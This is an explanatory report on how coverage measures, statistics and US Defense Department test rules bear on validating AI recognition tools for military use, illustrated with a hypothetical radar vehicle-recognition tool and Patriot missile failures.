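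The first demonstration used aerial pictures of aircraft in California. A model trained on pictures from the south of the state did worse in the north, while a model trained in the north did not lose accuracy in the south. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports that the northern pictures contained 98 per cent of the pairs in the southern ones, but the southern pictures contained only 88 per cent of the pairs in the northern ones, giving set-difference scores of 2 and 12 per cent. The model lost accuracy in the case with the 12 per cent score. The southern collection was about twice as big, with roughly 22,000 pictures against 10,000, according to SERC (2020), a US research centre for systems engineering. The result is suggestive but rests on one pair of regions.

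Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in an earlier paper of the same title, ran a more detailed experiment for the US Army Research Laboratory. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotations. They described every image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and a "region". To assign regions, they compressed each image with a second network, plotted the results on a flat map and divided the map into 25 squares. An image counted as uncovered if it combined any two factor values that never appeared together in the upright images.

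| Rotation | Pairs absent from upright images (per cent) | Accuracy, all images (per cent) | Accuracy, covered images (per cent) | Accuracy, uncovered images (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7 | 95 | 96 | 81 |
| 30° | 5 | 75 | 76 | 51 |
| 45° | 10 | 44 | 49 | 18 |
| 60° | 7 | 27 | 31 | 10 |
| 75° | 7 | 20 | 24 | 9 |
| 90° | 9 | 17 | 21 | 9 |

At every angle, the network was much less accurate on the uncovered images, so the measure is a good way to pick out hard test cases. However, it was a poor predictor of overall accuracy. The share of absent pairs stayed between 5 and 10 per cent while accuracy fell from 95 to 17 per cent, and at 90° the network misclassified about four in five of the covered images.

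The reverse comparison, which counts pairs in the upright images that are absent from the rotated ones, did rise steadily, from 4 to 28 per cent. Cody and colleagues base their claim of a correlation mainly on this comparison. But a model should not fail merely because a test lacks something it has already seen. More likely, both figures changed because the images were rotated. The list had no factor for rotation, and map region was the only listed factor that changed much with it. When the researchers left out map region, they found no correlation between coverage and error.

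Testers can also use experiments to find which factors belong on the list. Lanus and Freeman describe a procedure for this. Researchers leave one combination out of the training data, train a new model from scratch, and compare its accuracy on test images with and without that combination. They repeat this for each combination, keeping the training set the same size. For satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, type of landscape and hour of the day affected both the share of detections that were correct and the share of aircraft found. Season affected only the share found, and the satellite's viewing angle affected neither.

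The evidence is stronger for some factors than for others. According to figures from Lanus and colleagues, the probability of seeing so large an effect by chance was below 0.3 per cent for landscape and hour, but about 2 to 3 per cent for resolution and 4 per cent for season. The researchers tested five factors, so one result at the 4 per cent level could easily be luck. The finding about viewing angle does not carry over to radar, where changes of angle do some of the worst damage.

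Adding images to fill the gaps does not always improve a model. Lanus and Freeman report that adding a few images chosen by set difference improved the aircraft model more than adding the same number at random. With the digits, Cody and colleagues found that retraining only on uncovered images did not help, and that mixing them into a random sample made the result worse. Drawing images from the whole map region around each gap did help. Training on a few unusual cases may be a poor way to teach a model a new condition.

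### Distance and density

The measures described so far treat a condition as present or absent. Other measures calculate how far a new sample is from the existing data.

Some coverage measures are geometric. Engineers plot each sample as a point, with one axis per factor, and draw a boundary around all the points. The usual boundary is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them. If the vehicle tool's developers flew only at 15° and 45°, the hull would also include 30°, so a later flight at 30° would not raise the score. Another method draws a sphere around each sample and adds up the volume, but the result depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100 per cent. Stefani and colleagues summarise a comparison by Hirschle and colleagues, who preferred to estimate the density of samples because this shows where data are sparse and works better with many factors.

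Statistical measures compare proportions. A common one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = sum over levels of P × ln(P / Q),

where P is the share of data a level should have and Q is the share it does have. If snow should make up 25 per cent of the vehicle tool's test images but makes up only 1 per cent, D is 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.01) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.99), or about 0.60. Identical proportions give 0.

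In a second study of collision avoidance, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) suggest treating any score of 0.5 or more as a fail. Their data on altitude differences filled about 90 per cent of the bands but scored 1.04. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, whereas the intended distribution extended 2,800 feet above and below it. A suite can therefore include almost every condition but contain very little data for some of them, which can limit what a passed test proves about performance in operation.

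These scores are less objective than they look. A second statistic, Cramér's V, rated the same altitude data "good". Experts assumed the intended distribution, and the researchers suggested the pass marks themselves. An empty level also makes D infinite, because the formula divides by zero, so Stefani and colleagues replace each zero with one in a million. With no snow images, the vehicle tool would score 2.9 using that replacement, but 1.2 using one in a thousand.

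It is also possible to measure distance inside the network, which avoids the need for a list of factors. "Surprise" measures record how strongly each neuron (one of the network's small computing units) responds to a test image, and compare that pattern with the responses to the training images. If the neurons varied independently, one such measure, the Mahalanobis distance, would be

d = square root of the sum of ((a − m) / s)²,

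where a is a neuron's response to the new image, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of its responses in training. The full version also allows for neurons that tend to respond together. Testers divide the range of distances into bands and count how many the suite fills.

However, a network's own responses can be misleading, because they reflect only the features it has learned to detect. A model that recognises grass instead of turrets may respond to an unfamiliar launcher on familiar grass much as it did to the tanks in its training images. An alternative is to train a separate network to learn the main ways images differ, and then count combinations of those features. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. But the separate network also learns from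 existing images, so it cannot learn what snow looks like if they were all taken in summer.

### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Engineers usually measure the coverage of tests for conventional safety-critical software by how much of the program the tests have run. Life-critical aviation software must meet a strict version, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In simplified form, Patriot's rule in 2003 labeled an object a missile if it flew like an anti-radiation missile and did not answer the identification query. Three tests satisfy MC/DC for this rule, one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. None of them would show that a Tornado coming in to land also fits the missile profile.

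A neural network contains hardly any decisions of this kind. Its code multiplies and adds the same lists of learned numbers for every image. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested 15 networks that did jobs such as recognising digits, steering cars and detecting malicious files. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of each network's code. Ten summer images would probably achieve full code coverage for the vehicle tool too.

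*DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage as a replacement:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed a threshold for at least one input / all neurons.

The same ten inputs never activated more than 34 per cent of a network's neurons, and they activated less than 2 per cent in the large image classifiers. Neuron coverage therefore at least distinguishes a tiny test suite from a large one. A higher threshold lowers coverage because fewer neurons count as active. Pei and colleagues used the measure to generate new inputs on which similar networks disagreed. In three trials with digits, aiming for high neuron coverage made the generated images more varied but produced about 10 to 14 per cent fewer disagreements. The researchers argue that the extra disagreements in the runs without this aim were mostly repeats of the same fault.

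Researchers have since proposed well over a dozen variants, listed in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). Some divide each neuron's normal range into sections and count the sections the tests reach, while others count responses outside that range. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) includes a version of MC/DC adapted to neurons.

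Neuron coverage is of doubtful use for finding faults. In 2019 Li and colleagues reported that, for ordinary images, the number of errors a test set exposed did not correlate with its neuron coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the finding stated in its title. Cody and colleagues say that their experiment with rotated digits refutes Li's group. But they counted combinations of factors in the images and did not measure neurons, so they defended the general idea of coverage without answering the criticism of neuron coverage.

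A prominent later variant, called neural coverage, uses the variance of neurons' responses, and Kim and colleagues show that it can fall when testers add tests. Suppose a neuron's responses to two images are +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two images with responses of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The inventors address this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 62.5 if the milder pair comes first and 100 if it comes second. In experiments, the order changed the score by up to about 10 per cent. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot express it as a percentage or tell when they have finished.

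A more basic objection for a military tester is that an unactivated neuron does not correspond to anything a planner can book, such as a range, a month or a type of net. If no test combined snow with netting, the planner can book one that does.

### Deriving the list from recorded data

Experts normally write the list of operating conditions early in development. They can usually state the range of each factor but find it much harder to say how the factors limit one another, such as how landing speed depends on weather and visibility. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) propose deriving the conditions from recorded operations instead.

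Their method surrounds each recorded sample with a smooth hill. The height of the hill is 1 at the sample and falls towards 0 with distance, and the overall value at any point x combines the hills:

a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … .

A point belongs to the operational design domain if a(x) reaches a set threshold. Suppose the vehicle tool has records at depression angles of 20° and 30°, each with a bell-shaped hill whose standard deviation is 4°. At 25° each hill has a height of about 0.46, so a(x) is 1 − 0.54², or about 0.71. At 40° it is about 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, 25° is inside the domain and 40° is outside. The method sets the widths of the hills from the spacing of the samples and the threshold from held-back data. If engineers know that certain conditions lie outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby hills until a(x) falls below the threshold there.

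A domain derived this way would describe the tested conditions more accurately than "any time of year". If every record came from between May and September and included the air temperature, a January flight at minus ten degrees would fall outside the domain. But the method can use only what somebody recorded as a number. If the files contain angle, altitude and speed but neither date nor temperature, the method can't distinguish a flight over snow from one over grass. The resulting domain also describes where the system has been used, which may differ from where a commander wants to use it next.

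### Choosing which conditions to fly

A coverage measure identifies gaps but does not rank them by importance. Work on how to choose test conditions for automatic target recognition (ATR) includes *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance* (Zelnio, Garber and colleagues, 2024). Testers can build the smallest suite that contains every pair of factor values. For continuous factors, they can use Latin hypercube sampling, which splits each factor's range into as many bands as there are tests and uses each band once, but does not guarantee that any particular pair is tested. They can also favour conditions that are common in operation or especially dangerous.

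Some conditions cost far more to change than others, so the plan with the fewest tests is not always the cheapest. An aircraft can circle a parked vehicle and image all four sides at three depression angles in one sortie, and a crew can add or remove a net in minutes. Snow and a different town are much harder to arrange. Suppose the vehicle tool's testers visit each of the 20 combinations of ground surface and surroundings once. On each visit they can vary the other four factors in 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 ways, which gives all 1,440 combinations. A suite with only full pair coverage also needs 20 visits, so testing every combination takes more flying time but doesn't require waiting for additional winters.

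In this plan, the 72 passes on one visit share the same vehicles, patch of ground and weather. A model that fails on one pass may fail on many others for the same local reason, so the passes provide less evidence than 72 independent trials would. Coverage counts do not reflect this difference. They also do not show how much coverage is enough, a question for which the US Department of Defense has its own adequacy criteria.

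### Factors that nobody listed

Suppose the testers complete all 1,440 combinations, with a newly serviced radar each time. They have then covered 100 per cent of both the combinations and the pairs, but only because the list of factors omits the condition of the antenna, which gets dirty in the field. If the list had included the antenna as a seventh factor, with the levels clean, dusty and iced, there would have been 4,320 combinations and 244 pairs, and the same flights would have covered 33 per cent of the combinations and 83 per cent of the pairs.

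All the measures that start from a list share this weakness. A finer grid or larger combinations cannot fix it, because both use only factors already on the list. In 1991, Patriot's engineers could have tested every combination of target speed, altitude and direction and reported complete coverage, but if they had restarted the computer each morning, they would have missed the timing error that grew the longer it ran. Measures that start from recorded data have a similar weakness, because they can reflect only differences that the sensors or the network picked up.

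## What does a passed test prove about performance in operation?

A test score describes past trials, but the people who field a system need to know how it will perform in later ones. If the vehicle tool labels 94 per cent of its test patches correctly, the official who approves it expects roughly 94 per cent in the targeting cell. That expectation is reasonable if the test patches follow the same distribution as the operational ones, the trials are independent, and there are enough of them to make luck an unlikely explanation for the score. The testers must also have known what each patch showed, and the software must not have changed since the test.

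A fixed model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same patch, so it may seem odd to speak of its failure rate at all. The chance element lies in which patches arrive. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, therefore uses this definition:

failure probability = sum of P(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong.

Training determines which inputs the model gets wrong, but the probability of each input, P(x), depends on the season, the terrain and the enemy. The same model can therefore have different failure rates in July and January. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They added that engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

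### What a clean run of trials supports

The best possible test result is no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 clean trials support a failure rate of no more than about 1 per cent, and 3,000 support about 0.1 per cent.

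A tool with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would get through 300 trials without an error at most about one time in 20. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below 1 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to calculate the probability of future success directly. By their calculation, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure, and a one in 11 chance of running for another 10,000.

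Insisting on a perfect run also rejects good systems. A tool that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, half the permitted 1 per cent, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without an error. Testers can avoid this by running more trials and allowing some errors. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the number of trials as

n = (z₁ × √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²,

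where p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the rate the developers expect. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on how much risk the testers accept of rejecting a good system and of passing a bad one. If both risks are 5 per cent, each z is 1.645. With p₀ at 1 per cent and p at 0.5 per cent, the test then needs about 3,130 trials, in which the tool may make about 22 errors.

### When trials are not independent

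Trials are independent if the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. Successive camera images rarely meet this condition. Pai's example is software that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A network examines 12 successive images, and the software reports a sign if the network finds it in at least six. Pai allows the network to miss the sign in one image out of ten. If the misses were independent, the software would fail to report the sign about once in 20,000 approaches, well within the safety target of one in 5,000.

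But glare that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, and the software overlooks it on one approach in ten. Pai assumes that misses are independent only to set the requirement, and warns that testers cannot assume this when they verify that the software meets the requirement. One of Pai's calculations requires 26,393 independent images. A camera running at 30 frames a second records that many in 15 minutes, but few of those images would be independent.

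Repeated passes over parked vehicles cause the same difficulty for the vehicle tool. Suppose it makes no errors in 300 passes, but the aircraft flew them on ten visits of 30 passes each. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the formula

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of passes per visit and r is the correlation between results on the same visit. If r is 0.5, the 300 passes are worth about 19 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to roughly 15. Testers seldom know r, and they can't estimate it from a run without errors.

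### How the mix of conditions changes the score

A random sample of operational images would have the right distribution, but no such images exist before deployment. Testers therefore have to choose the conditions themselves, and their choice affects the score:

overall accuracy = sum over all conditions of (share of the condition × accuracy in it).

Suppose the vehicle tool is 95 per cent accurate in clear weather and 30 per cent accurate in snow. The snow figure is plausible, since Project Maven's accuracy reportedly fell below 30 per cent in bad weather.

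| Situation | Calculation | Overall accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 5 per cent snow | 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 30 | 91.75 |
| Deployment with 60 per cent snow | 0.40 × 95 + 0.60 × 30 | 56 |
| Same deployment, snow never tested | 0.40 × 95 + 0.60 × (0 to 100) | 38 to 98 |

The tool is the same in every row. If the requirement is 90 per cent, it passes the test and then gets nearly half its answers wrong in the field.

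In the last row, the test data are consistent with any operational accuracy from 38 to 98 per cent. The range is 60 points wide because 60 per cent of the operational images come from an untested condition. More clear-weather trials would not narrow it. Leaving snow out also raises the tool's test score from 91.75 to 95 per cent, even though it makes the test less informative.

The top of the range would fall to 95 per cent if the tool did no better in snow than in clear weather. An expert might reasonably assume this from knowledge of radar, but the test provides no evidence for it.

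Wiesbrock shows with a simpler example that two competent testers can disagree about the same system. A classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94 per cent accuracy, while the other reverses the numbers and reports 86 per cent. At Germany's actual ratio of about three dogs to four cats, accuracy would be 90.7 per cent. If the developer had promised 90 per cent, the first tester would have accepted the classifier and the second would have rejected it.

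Even an average with the right proportions can hide a bad result in one group. Wiesbrock describes a railway system that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It meets that limit on average because it almost never misses people with light skin, although it misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately. An armed force could do the same for each weather condition. A commander with a table of accuracy by condition could also calculate an average for the coming month's forecast.

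### Reweighting old results

Testers can sometimes correct a score for a new mix of conditions without running more trials. Suppose the invented test had 2,000 patches, 1,900 showing clear ground and 100 showing snow. The tool got 1,805 of the clear patches right (95 per cent) and 30 of the snowy ones (30 per cent). In the snowy deployment, snow's share rises from 5 to 60 per cent. To predict accuracy there, an analyst multiplies each condition's accuracy by its new share and adds the results, which gives 56 per cent. Each snowy patch now counts 12 times as much as it did in the original average.

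The reweighted score is less precise because it depends mainly on 100 patches. If the trials were independent, its margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 for the original score.

Reweighting is impossible if the test data contain no snowy patches, because the analyst would have to divide 60 per cent by zero to find the new weight. Wiesbrock therefore requires test data for every class of situation that occurs in operation with more than negligible probability. The records must also identify the condition, here which patches showed snow. Otherwise, an analyst has to label the patches before reweighting.

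Reweighting also assumes that the tool is as accurate in operational snow as it was in test snow. If the 100 patches all showed a light dusting on open fields, the 30 per cent figure may not apply to deep snow in a town. Wiesbrock proposes dividing conditions until the failure rate is about the same throughout each class, but concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources.

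### Wiesbrock's method: sampling by probability

Wiesbrock, of ITPower Solutions in Berlin, proposes putting the proportions into the test plan from the start. The method starts with an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur in the operational design domain, their properties and the relations between them. Testers divide each property into ranges, which splits the domain into classes similar to the boxes in partition coverage. They then assign a probability to each class, and Wiesbrock calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology.

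Because nobody could fill in thousands of probabilities by hand, modellers specify only how common each property is on its own and how properties depend on one another, for example that snow falls only when it is cold. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination. A program draws test cases at random according to these probabilities, so common situations appear more often than rare ones. It then replaces abstract terms with specific values, such as "fast" with 87 kilometres an hour, so that a simulator can render the scene. Testing ends when the number of cases reaches the total given by a formula like the one that produced the figure of 3,130 trials.

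Wiesbrock argues that combinatorial suites, which cover all pairs or triples of conditions, cannot support statistical conclusions without information about how common those conditions are. In the 20-test suite that covers every pair of the vehicle tool's conditions, for example, snow has to appear once with each of the five kinds of surroundings, so it makes up exactly a quarter of the tests, whatever the climate. With the invented accuracies, the tool would be expected to score about 79 per cent, which does not match its expected accuracy in either the 5 per cent or the 60 per cent snow case. Reweighting the results could not fully correct this, because 20 tests leave at least 1,420 of the 1,440 full combinations untested.

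Experimental support comes from *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024). They tested an object detector on sets of photographs that covered all combinations of two, three or four properties. None of these sets reproduced the developer's quality figures. In a second experiment, they tested a classifier of pedestrians' attributes with a stated accuracy of about 95.5 per cent. Sampling all classes equally gave a result clearly different from that figure. Matching the frequency of each property brought the result closer, and modelling the links between properties brought it closer still.

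These results support the method's arithmetic more than its use in the field. Wiesbrock and Großmann drew the pedestrian test images from the classifier's own training dataset, so they recovered a known average and did not predict performance in a new setting. Wiesbrock calls the railway model rudimentary, and a thorough trial on a real AI system is still to come.

Military users would also find the probabilities harder to obtain. A modeller can look up how many dogs live in Germany or how often it snows in a region, but there are no published figures for how often an enemy will park launchers under netting beside a tree line. The enemy can also change that frequency on purpose.

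### Finding faults and estimating rates

Combinatorial suites remain useful for finding faults, their intended purpose. Suppose the vehicle tool always fails on netted tanks in snow at a steep angle, and that this combination makes up one operational image in 1,000. A representative sample would need about 3,000 images to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. Testing all 1,440 combinations once would take fewer than half as many trials and would be certain to include it. Cody and colleagues similarly used combinatorial coverage to pick hard test images for their digit classifier.

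Wiesbrock argues that a single wrong answer proves little about a learned model, because such models always make some errors and developers cannot repair them one at a time. This is a fair objection to treating every error as a bug, but it is weaker when errors cluster in one condition, because developers can then collect more training data for that condition or exclude it from permitted use.

Testers can combine the two purposes by sampling each condition separately and then weighting the results. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend starting with a small random trial to estimate the failure rate in each class, then running more tests in the classes that contribute most to the uncertainty. If a class has had no failures in n tests, they enter its rate as 1/(n + 1) instead of zero, so that a few lucky trials don't make the system look perfect in that class. For the snowy deployment, the standard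 allocation rule would put about 1,520 of 2,000 tests in snow, which would cut the margin of error from about 5 points to less than 2.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

A few thousand well-chosen trials may be enough to measure the error rate of a recognition tool that is wrong several per cent of the time. Some uses require much lower error rates, as Patriot did in 2003 because so many friendly aircraft were flying. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system makes no more than one error in a million would take about three million independent trials without a failure.

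Reliability targets in civil aviation are even stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

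Fixing the faults found in testing improves reliability, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command-and-control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to be found first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less.

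Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and have the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of three versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli point out that confirming this independence would take the same impossible amount of testing. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are harder than others. Three recognition models trained on the same summer images would probably also fail together in snow.

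### What design arguments and field data add

Before testing begins, testers may already know that the developers used a sound method, that similar products have worked well, or that someone has proved part of the design correct. Littlewood and Strigini accept all of this as evidence but think it adds only modest confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, they put the probability that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes give about 92 per cent. Even this estimate holds only if the new product resembles the old ones, and engineers have no agreed way to measure that resemblance. A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave something out.

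Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that their basic argument still held. They denied having set one numerical limit for all software, saying that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but doubt then shifted to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that checked the results was correct. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) still writes that expensive analyses that predict very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong".

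Design arguments work best where engineers can understand the mechanism. In 1991 an engineer could have calculated Patriot's clock error from the length of its registers, without running the system for 100 hours. Nobody can calculate a recognition model's accuracy in snow from its parameters, but knowledge of the sensor may still help. If measurements showed that a thin layer of dry snow barely alters a vehicle's radar echo, testers would have some reason to expect the tool to recognize a vehicle under such a layer.

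Field data can supply the missing evidence more directly. Suppose analysts later establish what 100 randomly chosen snowy patches from the deployment showed, and find that the tool had labelled 30 correctly. If the patches are independent, the range of 38 to 98 per cent shrinks to about 51 to 61 per cent. But analysts have to check patches regardless of how the tool labelled them. If they follow up only the vehicles it labelled as tanks, they will learn how many of those labels were wrong, but not how many tanks it labelled as lorries.

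## What do American military test rules require?

The US Department of Defense (DoD) requires testers to include unfamiliar conditions in the operational tests of many AI-enabled systems, but lets them choose which conditions and how many. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, set this rule in *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.101), which took effect on December 9, 2024. A programme that followed the manual closely would probably have discovered that nobody had tested the vehicle tool in snow. Since 2025, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered DOT&E to halve its staff and told officials to remove testing requirements that slow the use of AI.

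The manual's details may have changed since 2024. In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to align all existing AI policy guidance with a new strategy, and DOT&E had already planned to update the manual as test methods for newer kinds of AI matured.

### Which systems the manual covers

The manual counts any software, hardware or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI as an AI-enabled system, including software that only makes predictions or recommendations. This covers the vehicle tool, even though an officer makes the decision. The manual applies to every standard acquisition route and to programmes with their own arrangements, such as missile defence. It is less clear whether it applies when a service adds a model to equipment already in the field, as the National Academies found the Air Force doing in 2023.

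DOT&E focused on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test methods for it are the most mature. It left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which produces new text, images or plans. Other DoD test rules may still apply to the excluded systems.

This exclusion has become more important since 2024. One project in the January 2026 strategy develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, and such agents usually run on generative models. If the targeting cell connected a language model to the vehicle tool to read its labels and draft target recommendations, the manual would cover the model that labels the patches but not the one that writes the recommendations the officer reads.

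### Four sets of data

To the usual training, validation and test sets, the manual adds a fourth, which testers keep to themselves:

| Dataset | Purpose | Relation to the other data | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Set the model's parameters | May be real, synthetic or both | Yes |
| Validation | Check learning and tune settings | From the same population as the training data | Yes |
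| Test | Measure what the finished model can and cannot do | May be from the same population | Yes |
| Independent test | Evaluate performance in operation | Shares no item with the other sets and includes out-of-distribution (OOD) samples | No |

The ordinary test set may come from the same summer flights as the training data, so a good score on it shows little about how the system will perform in winter. The independent test set must represent operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and mix familiar kinds of examples with new ones to show whether the system still works when conditions change. Developers never see this set, so they cannot tune the model to it.

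The rule against shared items does not prevent data leakage, because neighbouring frames of one video count as different items. The manual does not require testers to hold out whole flights or sites.

The manual also does not specify how many OOD samples the set needs or what they should show. A single snowy patch would arguably satisfy the wording. Even if the set had 20 independent snowy patches and the tool labelled them all correctly, testers could conclude only that it fails less than about 14 per cent of the time in such snow, at 95 per cent confidence.

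The manual tells testers to use existing scenarios for the independent set, such as those DoD uses for defence planning. This ties the test to missions the department expects, but it also builds the planners' assumptions into the test. Patriot's designers also worked from a scenario, and it was wrong about how long crews would run the system.

Testers can recognise a sample as new only if they know what data the developers used for training. The manual therefore requires programme managers to give them access to the training data, the accompanying records and the model's technical specifications. It also directs test organisations to help write this access into contracts. Testers who get this access no longer face the access problem that Seif and colleagues described. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Air Force still complained that suppliers' proprietary models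 lacked transparency, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary on a site that doesn't name its writers.

### Why there is no minimum coverage

Operational testers must define criteria for deciding whether a test is adequate. The Department of Defense manual gives two examples and allows others. The first measures how similar the test data are to the training data. The second compares the data with the operational environment by checking which combinations of features are present, such as snow with a tree line. Set-difference coverage and combinatorial coverage are measures of these kinds.

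Similarity is hard to interpret by itself. Desert images would differ greatly from the vehicle tool's temperate summer images, but testers would learn little from them about a temperate January. Comparing the data with the operational environment avoids this problem, if someone has described that environment properly.

The manual sets no numerical threshold for either measure. A single threshold for all systems would be hard to defend, because coverage depends on which conditions the testers list. The vehicle tool's six factors produce 181 pairs of conditions, and only 17 of those pairs include snow. A test suite with no snow could therefore contain the other 164 pairs and reach 91 per cent coverage, enough to meet a 90 per cent threshold.

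A better rule might require enough trials in every listed condition to estimate the error rate. That would expose the lack of trials in snow, unless the programme shortened its list to save money. Somebody would still have to judge whether the list was adequate.

Under the manual, that judgement belongs partly to DOT&E, which reviews and approves operational test plans for programmes on its oversight list and can approve exceptions to the manual for them. A DOT&E reviewer who noticed that all the vehicle tool's flights took place in summer could send the plan back.

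Other provisions would help the reviewer notice. Each programme must prepare data cards, short documents that record the source of its data and the collection method. Test plans must also explain how the test data relate to the training data, for example how well they cover the expected operational conditions. If a data card showed that every flight took place between May and September, and the requirement called for use "at any time of year", the reviewer would easily see the gap.

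### At the edge of the envelope

Test plans must take account of conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, but the manual tells planners to do this by choosing test cases "within" the performance envelope. Snow tests fit this wording because the vehicle tool's stated domain includes winter. But a crew might use the tool at a depression angle of 60 degrees, beyond its stated limit of 45, and the provision, read literally, does not require anyone to test it at that angle.

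The manual also requires testers to assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected envelope, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. Both are difficult to assess unless representative users operate the system outside that envelope. For the vehicle tool, testers could show officers a list built from images taken at 60 degrees, including mislabelled lorries, and record how many errors the officers catch.

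Testers also have to define the "operational space" and explain, with evidence, how the system performs across all of it. This is probably the manual's most ambitious requirement, and a report that gave only an overall accuracy of 94 per cent would not meet it. Testers don't have to test every combination of conditions, because the manual lets them limit testing according to risk and use accredited simulations for rare or dangerous conditions.

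### When a system needs testing again

Under the manual, testing continues after a system is fielded. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger a new test. Test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift, a gradual change in the inputs a system receives, and must support ways to alert users, switch the system off or return to an earlier version. The manual lists new sensors, new data feeds and changing threats as reasons to measure performance again. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit different hardware.

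Each programme chooses what triggers a new test. The vehicle tool's manager could require one before the first winter deployment, or whenever a unit connects a different radar. A trigger based on accuracy would be weaker, because the targeting cell would first have to use the tool in snow and someone would then have to identify the mislabelled vehicles. Until then, officers would be acting on the labels.

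### Advice for developmental testers

DoD published two guidebooks for developmental testers in 2025. Guidebooks give advice and do not bind programmes in the way a manual does.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small input changes can alter a model's output, models have very many parameters, and the output depends on the training data in complicated ways. Developers also change their models often. Testers therefore cannot safely generalise from particular tests to the decisions officials need to make.

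The guidebook recommends that testers join a project at the start, when they can still influence the requirements and the plans for using the system. A tester who asked then what "any time of year" meant could get winter flights added to the data collection. The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check properties of a design. A proof might show that the vehicle tool always displays a warning when the depression angle exceeds 45 degrees. But proving that the tool recognises tanks in snow would first require a mathematical description of how every tank looks in snow.

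The guidebook does not focus on software that follows rules written by people, on the grounds that such software raises no new problems for testers. That may be true of the test methods, but the false alarm at Thule and the loss of the Tornado both involved this kind of software. A programme that searches for unfamiliar conditions only when testing learned models could repeat those mistakes.

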